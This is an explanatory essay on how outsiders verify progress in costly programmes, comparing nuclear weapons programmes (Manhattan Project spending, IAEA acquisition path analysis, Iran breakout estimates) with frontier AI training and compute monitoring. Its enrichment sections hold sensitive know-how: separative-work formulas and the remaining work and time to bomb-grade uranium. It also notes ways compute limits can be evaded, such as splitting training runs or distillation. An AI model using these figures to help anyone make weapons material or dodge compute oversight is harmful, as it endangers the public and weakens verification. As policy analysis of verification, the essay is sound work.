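# Verifying Progress in Costly Technology Programmes with Hidden Intermediate Stages

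## How a programme can spend heavily and show no product

Verifying progress in a technology programme means judging from outside how far it has got towards its goal. Governments have done this for nuclear weapons since the 1940s, and researchers now attempt it for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Progress is fairly easy to judge when the unfinished product already looks like the finished one, as a ship's hull does. It is much harder to judge when most of the money goes on intermediate stages, which are necessary steps whose output may not resemble the final product.

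The Manhattan Project, the American effort that built the first atomic bombs, spent most of its money on plants that made bomb material. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which takes its figures from an official history, puts the total to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion in the dollars of the time. About 63 per cent of that, $1.19 billion, went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where enormous plants separated out the rare form of uranium that a uranium bomb needs. Hanford in Washington State, where reactors made plutonium, the other bomb material, took $390 million, or 21 per cent. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapons, took $74 million, or 4 per cent. In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein estimates that about 80 per cent of the money went to the plants that made bomb material, and concludes that the bomb was more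 an industrial project than a scientific one.

Nearly all of that money was spent before the project had a weapon to show. By mid-1944 it was spending $100 million a month and, as Gosling records in *The Manhattan Project* (2010), nobody could be sure of a bomb in time for the war. The first device exploded in a test on 16 July 1945, three weeks before Hiroshima. In his announcement of the Hiroshima bombing, reprinted in Teaching American History's *Press Release Alerting the Nation About the Atomic Bomb*, President Harry Truman said that construction had employed 125,000 people at its peak and that few of the workers knew what they were making. They saw "great quantities of material going in" and "nothing coming out".

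### The AI counterpart

An AI company's product is a model. To train it, software repeatedly adjusts a vast set of numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples it is given. Training uses compute, which means both the computing work and the chips that do it. Engineers measure the work in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The final training run produces the released model, but most of a company's research and development (R&D) compute is used for other things.

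*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates the split in spending between final training runs and other R&D computing at OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, and at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share on final training runs |
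|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training examples that models generate), basic research, and models that the companies never released.

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their totals when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. OpenAI's total comes from press reports of documents that investors saw in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. Those reports gave $3 billion for training and another $1 billion for research compute, a cost that the accounts spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that this meant two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion, for a 2024 total of $5 billion.

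None of the companies reported the cost of its final runs, so Denain and Wu worked most of them out from the estimated size of each run:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that the run achieves, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. At 25 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second needs about 1.1 million chip-hours, which cost about $2.2 million at $2 each. The study used ranges of 15 to 35 per cent for utilisation in the main phase of training and $1.50 to $3 for the hourly price, and those ranges alone vary the estimated cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of the period, Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware than about the FLOP, so it multiplied the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000)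 by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and an hourly price. Part of the evidence for the cluster's size was satellite imagery of a Microsoft site in Arizona.

The error bars are so wide that the differences between the three companies mean little. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run might have cost between $5 million and $51 million; at the top of that range, the company's share would be close to half. The OpenAI and Z.ai figures could be off by more without changing the conclusion. The measure is also biased. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic performed than of the money spent.

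It is also unclear whether the ratio still holds at present budgets. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts compute spending by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion of this on serving customers and, by the outlet's estimate, at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use. Anthropic does not report how much of the latter amount went to final training runs.

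The parallel with Oak Ridge is also limited because an AI company can skip some experiments if it learns from a rival which ideas work, whereas the Manhattan Project could not have made a uranium bomb without enriching uranium. For this reason, Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend proportionately more on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not. Some of the hidden spending in AI therefore pays for necessary stages and some for experiments that a later company could skip, and total spending does not show how much went to each.

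### From ore to bomb, and from chips to model

A uranium bomb programme begins with ore. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of the element with a different atomic weight) that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. The two isotopes behave alike chemically, so enrichment plants separate them using their difference in weight, which is about 1 per cent. Most kinds of equipment separate very little in a single pass, so the plant has to repeat the step many times. Engineers measure this effort in separative work units.

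Oak Ridge used three methods to enrich uranium. The K-25 plant pumped uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. S-50 used tall columns, hot on one side and cool on the other. Y-12 sent beams of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, where the lighter atoms follow a tighter curve. By early 1945 the slightly enriched output of K-25 and S-50 was going into Y-12, whose final-stage machines brought it to weapon grade. Chemists then turned the uranium into metal, and Los Alamos built it into a bomb that fired one piece of uranium into another down a gun barrel.

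At Hanford, reactors made plutonium by bombarding uranium with neutrons. The irradiated metal sat in storage for several weeks before chemical plants extracted the plutonium. The bomb that used it worked by implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides.

A frontier AI programme, which develops the most capable models, starts with specialised chips. The company buys or rents tens of thousands of them, in data centres that supply power, cooling and fast connections between the chips. Researchers gather and generate data and try out ideas on small models. They then make "derisking runs", larger trials that check whether a method still works as the scale grows. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, point out that these trials take time even when money is plentiful. The final training run follows, with a long first phase on general data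 and then further training that shapes the model's behaviour and skills. After testing, the company releases the model and runs it for customers (inference).

For an observer, the sequences differ most in what moves from one stage to the next. In a bomb programme it is metal or gas, which has a weight and which only certain plants can process, while in AI experiments it is knowledge and computer files. The chips stay where they are, and can run an experiment one day and serve customers the next.

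### Why outsiders cannot see a stage

Secrecy, ambiguity, unfamiliarity and a lack of intermediate output can each hide a stage. They often occur together, but an observer who mistakes one for another will look for the wrong remedy.

A programme may show no product because it is deliberately kept secret. The Manhattan Project was so secret that Truman needed extensive briefing on the bomb when he became president in April 1945. Espionage can defeat secrecy. According to Gosling, Soviet intelligence had been receiving information about the project since the summer of 1942. AI companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet about how they use their compute. Denain and Wu found that stock-market filings were their best source, but these don't cover companies that have not filed.

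Even when a plant's location is known, its purpose can be unclear because the same plant can serve civil or military ends. An enrichment plant that makes fuel for power stations can, with more passes, make material for bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2022) explains in its safeguards glossary that the Non-Proliferation Treaty preserves every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy. The existence of such a plant therefore does not establish what a state intends. AI data centres are even more ambiguous. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware. A photograph of a building full of busy chips cannot show whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

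Observers may also fail to recognise a stage because they do not know the route. In 1942 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American bomb research, concluded that thermal diffusion would take too long to contribute much. The US Navy kept developing it separately. In June 1944, with K-25 and Y-12 both in trouble, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, ordered a thermal diffusion plant, S-50, for Oak Ridge and gave the contractor ninety days to get its 2,142 columns running. A foreign analyst who shared Bush and Conant's view would have ignored the Navy's work. Similar errors recur in the history of nuclear intelligence. In AI, the unfamiliar route may be a cheap one. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, a practice known as distillation. An observer who judged MiniMax by the size of its experiments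 would miss such a practice.

Finally, some stages yield nothing that a visitor with full access could recognise as part of the product. By the end of February 1944, the Y-12 plant, which eventually cost $478 million, had made about 200 grams of uranium enriched to 12 per cent, containing some 24 grams of uranium-235. An AI experiment may produce only the finding that one method works better than another on a small model. In quantum computing, years of work on components can precede the first useful calculation. The observer of such a stage needs a technical measure of what it has achieved, since more access does not help much.

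### Is there a programme, how far along is it, and will it work?

These are separate questions, and evidence that settles one of them often passes for an answer to another.

Wartime Germany shows how observers can mistake the existence of a programme for progress. German scientists were studying nuclear fission, and Allied leaders feared a German bomb until the ALSOS intelligence mission examined the evidence in 1944. By Gosling's account, the German programme was little nearer to a weapon at the end of the war than at the start. Wellerstein argues that this was because it never came close to industrial production, whatever its physicists understood.

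A programme can also make visible progress and still face technical problems that could make it fail, and counting buildings or dollars will not reveal them. By July 1944, much of the construction in the very large programme at Oak Ridge and Hanford was done. Yet K-25 still lacked barriers of adequate quality, and on 17 July Los Alamos abandoned its gun design for plutonium because the reactor-made metal contained an isotope that would have set the bomb off too early. Implosion, which looked unlikely to work, was then the only use for the plutonium Hanford was to make. When the first Hanford reactor started up in September, it shut itself down within two days because xenon, a by-product of the reaction, was absorbing the neutrons. The engineers could overcome this only because they had installed extra fuel tubes against the objections of some of the scientists.

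The third question was answerable. In August 1944 General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, received a forecast that a uranium bomb would be ready by 1 August 1945, which proved right to within days. The forecasters knew the state of each process and had several routes to the same material, and outsiders seldom have either advantage.

The third question is also less sharply defined for AI. Unlike a bomb, which either explodes or fails, a training run nearly always produces some model, but it is uncertain what that model can do. An observer therefore has to specify a capability before asking whether a programme will reach it.

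### Monitoring, verification and declarations

Monitoring is collecting information about what a party does. Verification uses that information to judge whether a declaration is true or a commitment has been kept. For example, taking a satellite photograph of a new data centre is monitoring, and comparing the photograph with a company's list of its data centres, or with a promise not to build any, is verification. Without a declaration or commitment there is nothing to verify, and an observer can only estimate what the party is doing.

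Declared material and activities are those a party has reported to the verifier, and all others are undeclared. The IAEA uses "undeclared" more narrowly, for nuclear material or activities that the state had a duty to report but did not. In most countries without nuclear weapons, the agency has to detect three things: the removal of declared material from declared sites, undeclared production at a declared site (for example, when an operator secretly puts extra uranium in an inspected reactor to make plutonium), and undeclared material or activity anywhere else in the country. A declaration can therefore be accurate but incomplete, and checking the listed sites will not expose the omission. The IAEA began to strengthen its checks on completeness in 1993, after the discovery of undeclared nuclear work in some states under full safeguards.

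## Choosing which stages to watch

Inspectors who must look for undeclared nuclear work anywhere in a country cannot give every building and process the same attention. The IAEA decides where to look by working backwards from the material needed for a bomb. Its analysts list the routes by which a country could obtain that material, break each route into steps, and assign inspectors to detect those steps. The agency calls this acquisition path analysis. An observer could use the same method for any programme whose stages outsiders understand.

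### Listing the routes

The analysis ends at the bomb material. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), it does not cover building the weapon itself or whether the government wants one. Analysts consider only what is technically possible for that country.

*Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity* (Nakao, Elgebaly and colleagues, 2014) describes the steps in the agency's internal guide. Analysts gather what they know about the country's past, present and planned nuclear activities, then draw a diagram of the technically plausible paths. They assess whether the country could carry out each step and estimate how long each path would take.

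The IAEA gives the example of a country with two declared sites, a uranium conversion plant (which changes uranium from one chemical form to another) and a research reactor. One path to plutonium would be to remove uranium from the conversion plant, make it into targets (pieces designed for irradiation) at a secret workshop, irradiate them in the research reactor, and extract the plutonium at a secret reprocessing plant. The agency sets a technical objective for each of these four steps, such as detecting the removal of uranium or the misuse of the reactor. Inspectors can pursue two of the four objectives at sites they already visit. The workshop and the reprocessing plant could be anywhere, so the agency must rely on visits to other locations and on analysis at headquarters.

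The time estimate affects how much attention a path gets. According to Bytchkov and Cooley's *IAEA Safeguards System*, the agency treated a path as plausible if it could yield a significant quantity of weapons-usable material within five years. A significant quantity is the amount at which the IAEA says it cannot rule out that one explosive device could be made. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) sorts paths by whether they take two years or less, two to five years, or five years or more. Short paths get higher detection goals, as do paths that involve sensitive material or processes, such as separated plutonium or enrichment. Analysts turn the goal for a path into performance targets for its steps, then choose inspections and other measures to meet them.

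A simple model shows how detection at single steps adds up. If the chances of detecting the steps are p₁, p₂ and so on, and they are independent, then:

chance of detecting the path = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

The IAEA's older inspection rules counted a 20 per cent probability of detection as low, 50 per cent as medium and 90 per cent as high. If inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of detection at each of the two declared sites in the example and a 20 per cent chance at each of the secret ones, their chance of catching at least one step is 84 per cent. The real figure would be lower, because a country that hides one step well will probably hide the others well too.

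By the same arithmetic, steps that several paths share deserve more effort. Spent fuel already contains plutonium, so the country could instead take some from a reactor and go straight to reprocessing. If inspectors had a 50 per cent chance of detecting the removal and a 20 per cent chance of detecting the reprocessing, they would catch this shorter path 60 per cent of the time. Raising their chance of detecting reprocessing to 50 per cent would let them catch the shorter path 75 per cent of the time and the longer one 90 per cent of the time. The number of paths an objective covers is therefore one of the factors the IAEA uses to set priorities.

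All of this depends on the estimates of time and capability. Bytchkov and Cooley objected that the results varied with the judgement of the staff assigned to each country, and that nobody outside the agency's secretariat, including the country concerned, could examine the resulting plans. The IAEA has since standardised the method. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia and the United States, helped it define a model secret facility with standard times for processing a significant quantity. Standard times make countries comparable, but they can still be wrong. By mid-2025 the agency had applied the new procedure to 45 countries, in all of which it had already concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It was still adapting the procedure for countries where it had not reached that conclusion, where a mistaken estimate could matter most.

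### Five tests of a good stage to watch

Once an observer has a list of routes, five tests help to pick out the stages worth monitoring:

- Every route needs it. Otherwise the programme can go round it.
- It is costly to duplicate. If a programme can cheaply build a second, hidden version, watching the known one proves little.
- It looks different from permitted activity.
- It comes early enough for others to respond before the programme succeeds.
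- Outsiders can observe it at a level of intrusion that the other side will tolerate.

The table applies these tests to four possible stages. Its entries are rough judgements.

| Stage | Every route needs it | Costly to duplicate | Looks different from permitted activity | Early enough | Tolerable intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium) | Yes, though a country might buy or steal it | Yes; production needs specialised plants | Poor; similar plants make civil fuel | Usually | Yes; inspections reveal little about other forces |
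| Missile flight tests | Mostly; a country might buy a proven missile | Yes; each test uses up a missile and is hard to hide | Fair since about 1970, poor before | Late, but usually before deployment | Yes; radar can track flights |
| Biological production | Yes, but a small amount may be enough | No; ordinary equipment may do | Very poor | Doubtful; conversion can be quick | Poor; visits expose commercial processes |
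| AI chips | For now, to train a frontier model from scratch | Yes; a secret chip factory is infeasible today | Good for large clusters, very poor for their uses | Yes; chips must be in place before training | Good for counting chips, poor for examining their work |

Civil and military forms of fissile material are hard to tell apart, but governments still built a lasting inspection system around it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives two reasons. Obtaining the material is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, while design and assembly are relatively simple. Uranium and plutonium are also fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. A stage that nobody can avoid may therefore be worth watching even if it is hard to distinguish its civil and military forms.

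### Why missiles were easier to limit than biotechnology

Governments have accepted inspectors in nuclear plants but have never agreed on a standing system for checking biological facilities. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* attributes such differences to two properties of the technology.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civil uses of a technology. It depends on the technology's physical characteristics, how far military and civil development follow separate paths, how each side deploys the results, and how fast a civil version can become a military one. Integration is how widely the armed forces and civil industry use the technology. Verifiers need to see more when distinguishability is low, and high integration makes that access riskier for the government because an inspector checking one item may learn about many others.

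Technologies that are both hard to distinguish and highly integrated fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a dead zone, where an agreement needs close inspection that governments will not accept. Nuclear technology is outside the dead zone because it has few uses. West German officials worried in 1967 that inspectors would spy on their nuclear industry, but raised no security concern beyond that industry. Shipbuilding technology is widely used, but warships are easy to recognise by their guns and armour. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 therefore limited warships without inspections, and each government relied on its own intelligence.

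Long-range missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles in 1964, the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the missile force. American negotiators wanted to inspect both, the Soviet side refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Some scholars credit better reconnaissance satellites for this change. Vaynman and Volpe accept that satellites helped, but they point to a 1971 American intelligence estimate in which analysts distinguished missiles from space rockets by their design and launch facilities.

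Biotechnology became harder to verify as civil industry adopted it. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the building around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention bans the weapons but has no standing verification system. Daley adds that negotiations to create one ran into disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls, so the technology is only part of the reason it doesn't exist.

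Vaynman and Volpe checked their theory against 29 cases covering 24 weapon technologies. By their own coding, 23 cases support it strongly, one supports it moderately, and five neither support nor contradict it. The test is less demanding than it looks from these counts, because the theory predicts a severe but surmountable obstacle for narrow technologies that are hard to distinguish. They count both the successful nuclear agreement and the failed missile freeze as strong support. They also left out components such as microprocessors, so their cases offer no direct evidence about AI chips.

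### What AI chips reveal and what they hide

The case for watching chips begins with how few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, identify four points of concentration:

- ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns.
- SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only producers of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy.
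- TSMC makes almost all advanced logic, the circuits that do the calculating.
- TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the process that joins logic and memory into one unit.

A government with access to these companies could follow nearly all new frontier AI chips from the factory onwards. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can build a secret factory for such chips at present, because it would be too large and complex. But they assess only technical feasibility and set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. The concentration could also weaken, because a country that expected others to use these suppliers to control it would have good reason to develop its own.

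Monitoring chip production does not locate the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips that already exist, and better algorithms may reduce the number a programme needs. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as that number falls, searching for hidden clusters will become unworkable before secret factories become a serious problem, because even a factory for simpler chips would be easier to find than the small cluster it supplied.

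Chips reveal much less about what their owner is doing, because one cluster can switch between uses, including intelligence and military work. Daley observes that, to tell these uses apart, a monitor might ask for records of chip use, network traffic and training. Those records could also show how quickly a country can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks lie, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. On Vaynman and Volpe's two measures, the use of AI chips looks close to the dead zone.

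Nuclear inspectors can tell from a sample whether uranium has been enriched for a bomb, because bomb-grade uranium differs measurably from ordinary reactor fuel. Chip inspectors lack this advantage because a training run leaves a chip physically much the same.

The difficulty of verification therefore depends on the rule. Inspectors need to know what the chips are doing if an agreement bans a particular kind of training, but not if it caps the number of chips or requires owners to declare every large cluster. A cap, however, also restricts harmless work. Even for an observer with no agreement to enforce, a chip count is good evidence of what a programme could attempt but weak evidence of what it is attempting.

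### Why a final test is a poor thing to wait for

A nuclear explosion is among the most conspicuous indicators. Baker describes an international network of about 300 sensor stations that can detect one from far away. But a test explosion comes at the end of weapons development, and some programmes have skipped it.

The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima had never had a full nuclear test; the July 1945 test was of the plutonium design. Los Alamos was confident in the uranium bomb's simpler gun-type design, and enriched uranium was too scarce to use in a test. South Africa later built six gun-type uranium bombs and, by its own account, never exploded one. It disclosed the programme in 1993, after dismantling them. An observer who relied on a test as evidence would have believed that South Africa had no nuclear weapons during the years it had them.

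The absence of a nuclear test is somewhat better evidence against an implosion weapon than against a gun-type weapon, because implosion is harder to get right. But a government might skip testing if it accepts the risk of failure or obtains a proven design from abroad. Missile flight tests give more useful warning, because developers usually carry out several before deploying a new missile.

In AI, the nearest equivalent to the final test is a model's public release, which a company can delay or skip. Daley prefers to watch for the training run, since a large one needs chips, power and coordination and can produce evidence before the model is finished. Monitors who discover a prohibited run only after the developer has trained and copied the model are too late to prevent it. But watching training runs will not reveal every advance, because a developer can make an existing model more capable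 by letting it compute for longer before it answers.

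## Measuring how much of the work is done

Spending is a poor measure of progress because it can overstate how much of the work is done. Despite the Manhattan Project's spending on the Y-12 plant, the uranium the plant had made by the end of February 1944 represented, by the method explained below, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the enrichment work needed for a significant quantity. Judging progress by resemblance to the final product can understate it. Making power-station fuel at 4 per cent enrichment takes more than three-fifths of the work needed to make bomb material at 90 per cent, even though the two percentages are far apart.

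An observer needs to know how much work remains and how fast the programme can do it. Nuclear analysts can calculate the remaining enrichment work almost exactly. AI analysts count arithmetic operations instead, which is a much less reliable guide.

### The work stored in enriched uranium

An enrichment plant splits its feed into two streams: a product with more uranium-235 and a waste stream, called tails, with less. No uranium disappears on the way, so two balances must hold, one for all the uranium and one for the uranium-235:

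F = P + W

F·x_F = P·x_P + W·x_W

F, P and W are the masses of feed, product and tails in kilograms, and each x is the share of uranium-235 in that stream. MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) gives the separative work S as:

S = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The value function, V, measures how thoroughly a batch has been sorted. The term 2x − 1 is the share of uranium-235 minus the share of uranium-238, and the logarithm is of the ratio of those two shares. Both terms are zero for an even mixture, so V is zero there and rises as the material approaches either pure isotope. Very depleted tails therefore have a high value, though nobody could make a bomb from them. Separative work is the value of what comes out of the plant minus the value of what goes in.

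The physicist Paul Dirac developed this idea of value in 1941. As Barzashka and Oelrich explain in *Separation Theory*, the function has its odd shape so that a machine's separative work does not depend on the concentration of the gas it is processing. In an ideal plant, S is also proportional to the total flow of material through the machines, and so to the energy and equipment required.

The textbook example makes 1 kg of uranium at 90 per cent from natural uranium (0.711 per cent), leaving 0.3 per cent in the tails. The balances give 218.2 kg of feed and 217.2 kg of tails. The values are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so:

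S = (1 × 1.758) + (217.2 × 5.771) − (218.2 × 4.869) ≈ 193 SWU

(The figure of 193 comes from unrounded inputs; the rounded ones give a slightly different answer.) A significant quantity of highly enriched uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235, so at 90 per cent enrichment it weighs 27.8 kg. Producing it therefore takes about 5,360 SWU, which is also the figure Barzashka and Oelrich give.

The table repeats the calculation for material at intermediate levels. Its last column assumes a small plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year.

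| Starting material | SWU already spent per kg of uranium-235 | Share of the figure for 90% | SWU still needed for 27.8 kg at 90% | Time at 5,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0 | 0% | 5,360 | 391 days |
| 4% | 132 | 62% | 1,810 | 132 days |
| 20% | 192 | 89% | 510 | 37 days |
| 60% | 209 | 97% | 126 | 9 days |
| 90% | 214 | 100% | 0 | 0 days |

Most of the enrichment work comes early because that is when the plant removes most of the unwanted uranium-238. About 140 kg of natural uranium contains 1 kg of uranium-235. At 4 per cent enrichment, 25 kg contains the same amount, and at 20 per cent, 5 kg does, so the plant has far less material left to process.

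The remaining-work column shows slightly more progress than the percentages, with 66 per cent of the work done at 4 per cent enrichment. This is because some uranium-235 ends up in the tails of the second step, so the country must start that step with more than 25 kg of it, and the work done on the surplus also counts. Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, calculates progress this way and finds that producing reactor fuel at 5 per cent enrichment takes 71 per cent of the work needed for 93 per cent material.

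The operator chooses how much uranium-235 to leave in the tails, and a government in a hurry can save work by leaving more. Barzashka and Oelrich imagine a plant just big enough to fuel one large power reactor. In a year it could make material for 20 bombs from natural uranium, or for 52 from reactor fuel enriched to 3.3 per cent. Leaving 1.2 per cent in the tails instead of 0.3 would raise the second figure to 85, provided there was enough fuel.

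The same choice explains why experts disagree about uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Holdren puts it 97 per cent of the way to weapons grade, while Goldston (2026), in *Iran’s Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, puts it at 99 per cent. Goldston's total of 564 SWU for the remaining work matches a calculation that leaves the tails at 20 per cent, whereas Holdren reduces them to 0.3 per cent. The two-point difference doubles the remaining time. A single group of 175 Iranian IR-6 centrifuges, at the 912 SWU a year that Goldston derives from inspection reports, would need 25 days per weapon on his assumption and about 50 on Holdren's.

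### Breakout time and what it leaves out

Dividing the remaining work by the plant's capacity gives a breakout time. In nuclear policy, the end point is usually enough weapons-grade material for one bomb.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran shows how negotiators use the measure. It limited Iran to 5,060 first-generation centrifuges for enrichment and 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas enriched to 3.67 per cent. Holdren estimates that each of those machines could do 0.8 to 1 SWU a year, or about 4,000 to 5,100 SWU in total. The permitted gas contained roughly 200 kg of uranium, which represented about 940 SWU of work already done. The remaining work, some 4,400 SWU, would have taken the centrifuges between ten and a half and thirteen months. The American government published an estimate of at least one year.

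Breakout time then fell sharply as Iran installed better centrifuges and enriched to higher levels. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in May 2025 that Iran would need "probably less than one week". Holdren puts Iran's capacity before the June 2025 strikes at 60,000 SWU a year or more, enough in theory to enrich one bomb's worth of uranium from 60 per cent material within a day. Because the separative work would take so little time, the actual breakout time would depend mainly on how quickly engineers could rearrange the centrifuges and how many broke down.

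The largest omission is the work of building the weapon itself. After enrichment, a country has to turn the gas into metal, shape the metal into a core, and fit it into a device with explosives and a detonation system. It may also need to make the device small enough for a missile. Estimates of how long this work would take Iran vary widely. American intelligence estimated about a year in 2015, and General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, said "several months" in 2023. Holdren gives a range from one month to a year.

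A country may be able to design and build the other parts of a weapon while it enriches. If the two jobs run fully in parallel, the total time is that of the slower one:

time to a weapon = the longer of (time to make the material, time to prepare the weapon)

In 2015 American officials estimated that producing the material and building the weapon would each take about a year, so with both done in parallel the total was about a year. By spring 2022 they estimated that the material could take as little as one week, but that the weapon work would still take about a year. Breakout time, the time needed to produce the material, had fallen about fiftyfold, while the estimated time to a weapon had barely changed. The fall still mattered because outsiders had lost most of their time to react to enrichment, which is much easier to see at inspected plants than explosives work is in a workshop.

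American officials also based the one-year figure on Iran's declared plants, although they thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. A weapon does not need 90 per cent material. Holdren cites calculations in which 60 per cent material, substituted kilogram for kilogram in a simple implosion design, still explodes with about a quarter of the force, so a government that had 60 per cent material and accepted the smaller explosion would not need to enrich further.

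The Arms Control Association argues in *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) that breakout time measures capacity, not intention. Iran's breakout time fell from about twelve months in mid-2019 to between three and six months by June 2020, but the State Department reported that same month that Iran was not doing the key work of designing a weapon. The association adds that Iran would be unlikely to risk international pressure and possible military action for a single untested bomb. Producing enough material for several would take longer than the published breakout time.

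For these reasons the Congressional Research Service calls breakout time a "proxy measure". It worked well for comparing proposed limits on centrifuges, which is what the negotiators needed, but it was not a forecast of when Iran would have a bomb.

### Counting the arithmetic in a training run

The corresponding sum for AI is simpler:

time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation)

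Nvidia's H100, a common benchmark for AI chips, can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 of them perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29 days, and a run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 290 days.

An outside estimate gives similar numbers. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published in Transformer, cites Josh You of Epoch AI as estimating that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied about half of them for three months. At 40 per cent utilisation, 250,000 H100s would complete nearly 8 × 10^26 FLOP in that time.

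Legislators have adopted this unit because they can write it into a rule before anyone has tested the model. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish transparency reports and report serious safety incidents. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework. New York and Illinois have passed laws with the same threshold. New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's will require independent audits from 2028. The European Union's AI Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose models above 10^25 operations. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, a recent federal executive order sets no figure and leaves the choice to the director of the National Security Agency.

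None of these laws bans a model for its size, but some proposed treaties would. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which cap the compute used in any training run. The caps range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

| FLOP | Use as a threshold | Time on 100,000 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring begins in the strictest treaty proposal | 4 minutes | 3 |
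| 10^24 | Ban in the same proposal | 7 hours | 320 |
| 10^25 | EU law; ban in a second proposal | 3 days | 3,200 |
| 10^26 | California, New York and Illinois | 29 days | 32,000 |
| 10^27 | Ban in two further proposals | 290 days | 320,000 |

The last two columns assume 40 per cent utilisation throughout. A company with a large cluster could break the strictest limit in a working day but would need most of a year to break the loosest, so the choice of limit affects whether a warning can come in time.

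The strictest proposal comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They concede that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. Their ban would already cover new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. They expect models trained at the limit to keep improving, so they would also restrict research into better training methods.

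A rule also has to define which operations count. Developers could easily evade a limit on each training session by saving a model and resuming later. California therefore adds up the compute used in the original training and in any later fine-tuning or modification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). This resembles counting the work already done on enriched uranium. At the time of that comparison, New York's bill also covered smaller models distilled from large ones, because distillation transfers their abilities without repeating their training.

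### Why FLOP is the weaker measure

The separative work needed for an enrichment job depends only on the masses and concentrations of the uranium, so a better centrifuge makes each SWU cheaper but does not change how many are needed. In AI training, however, a better method reduces the number of FLOP needed to reach a given ability. Nobody knows the minimum, and no physical law relates the number of FLOP to what the finished model can do. Researchers have found regular relationships between compute and performance, but these hold for particular methods and change when the methods do.

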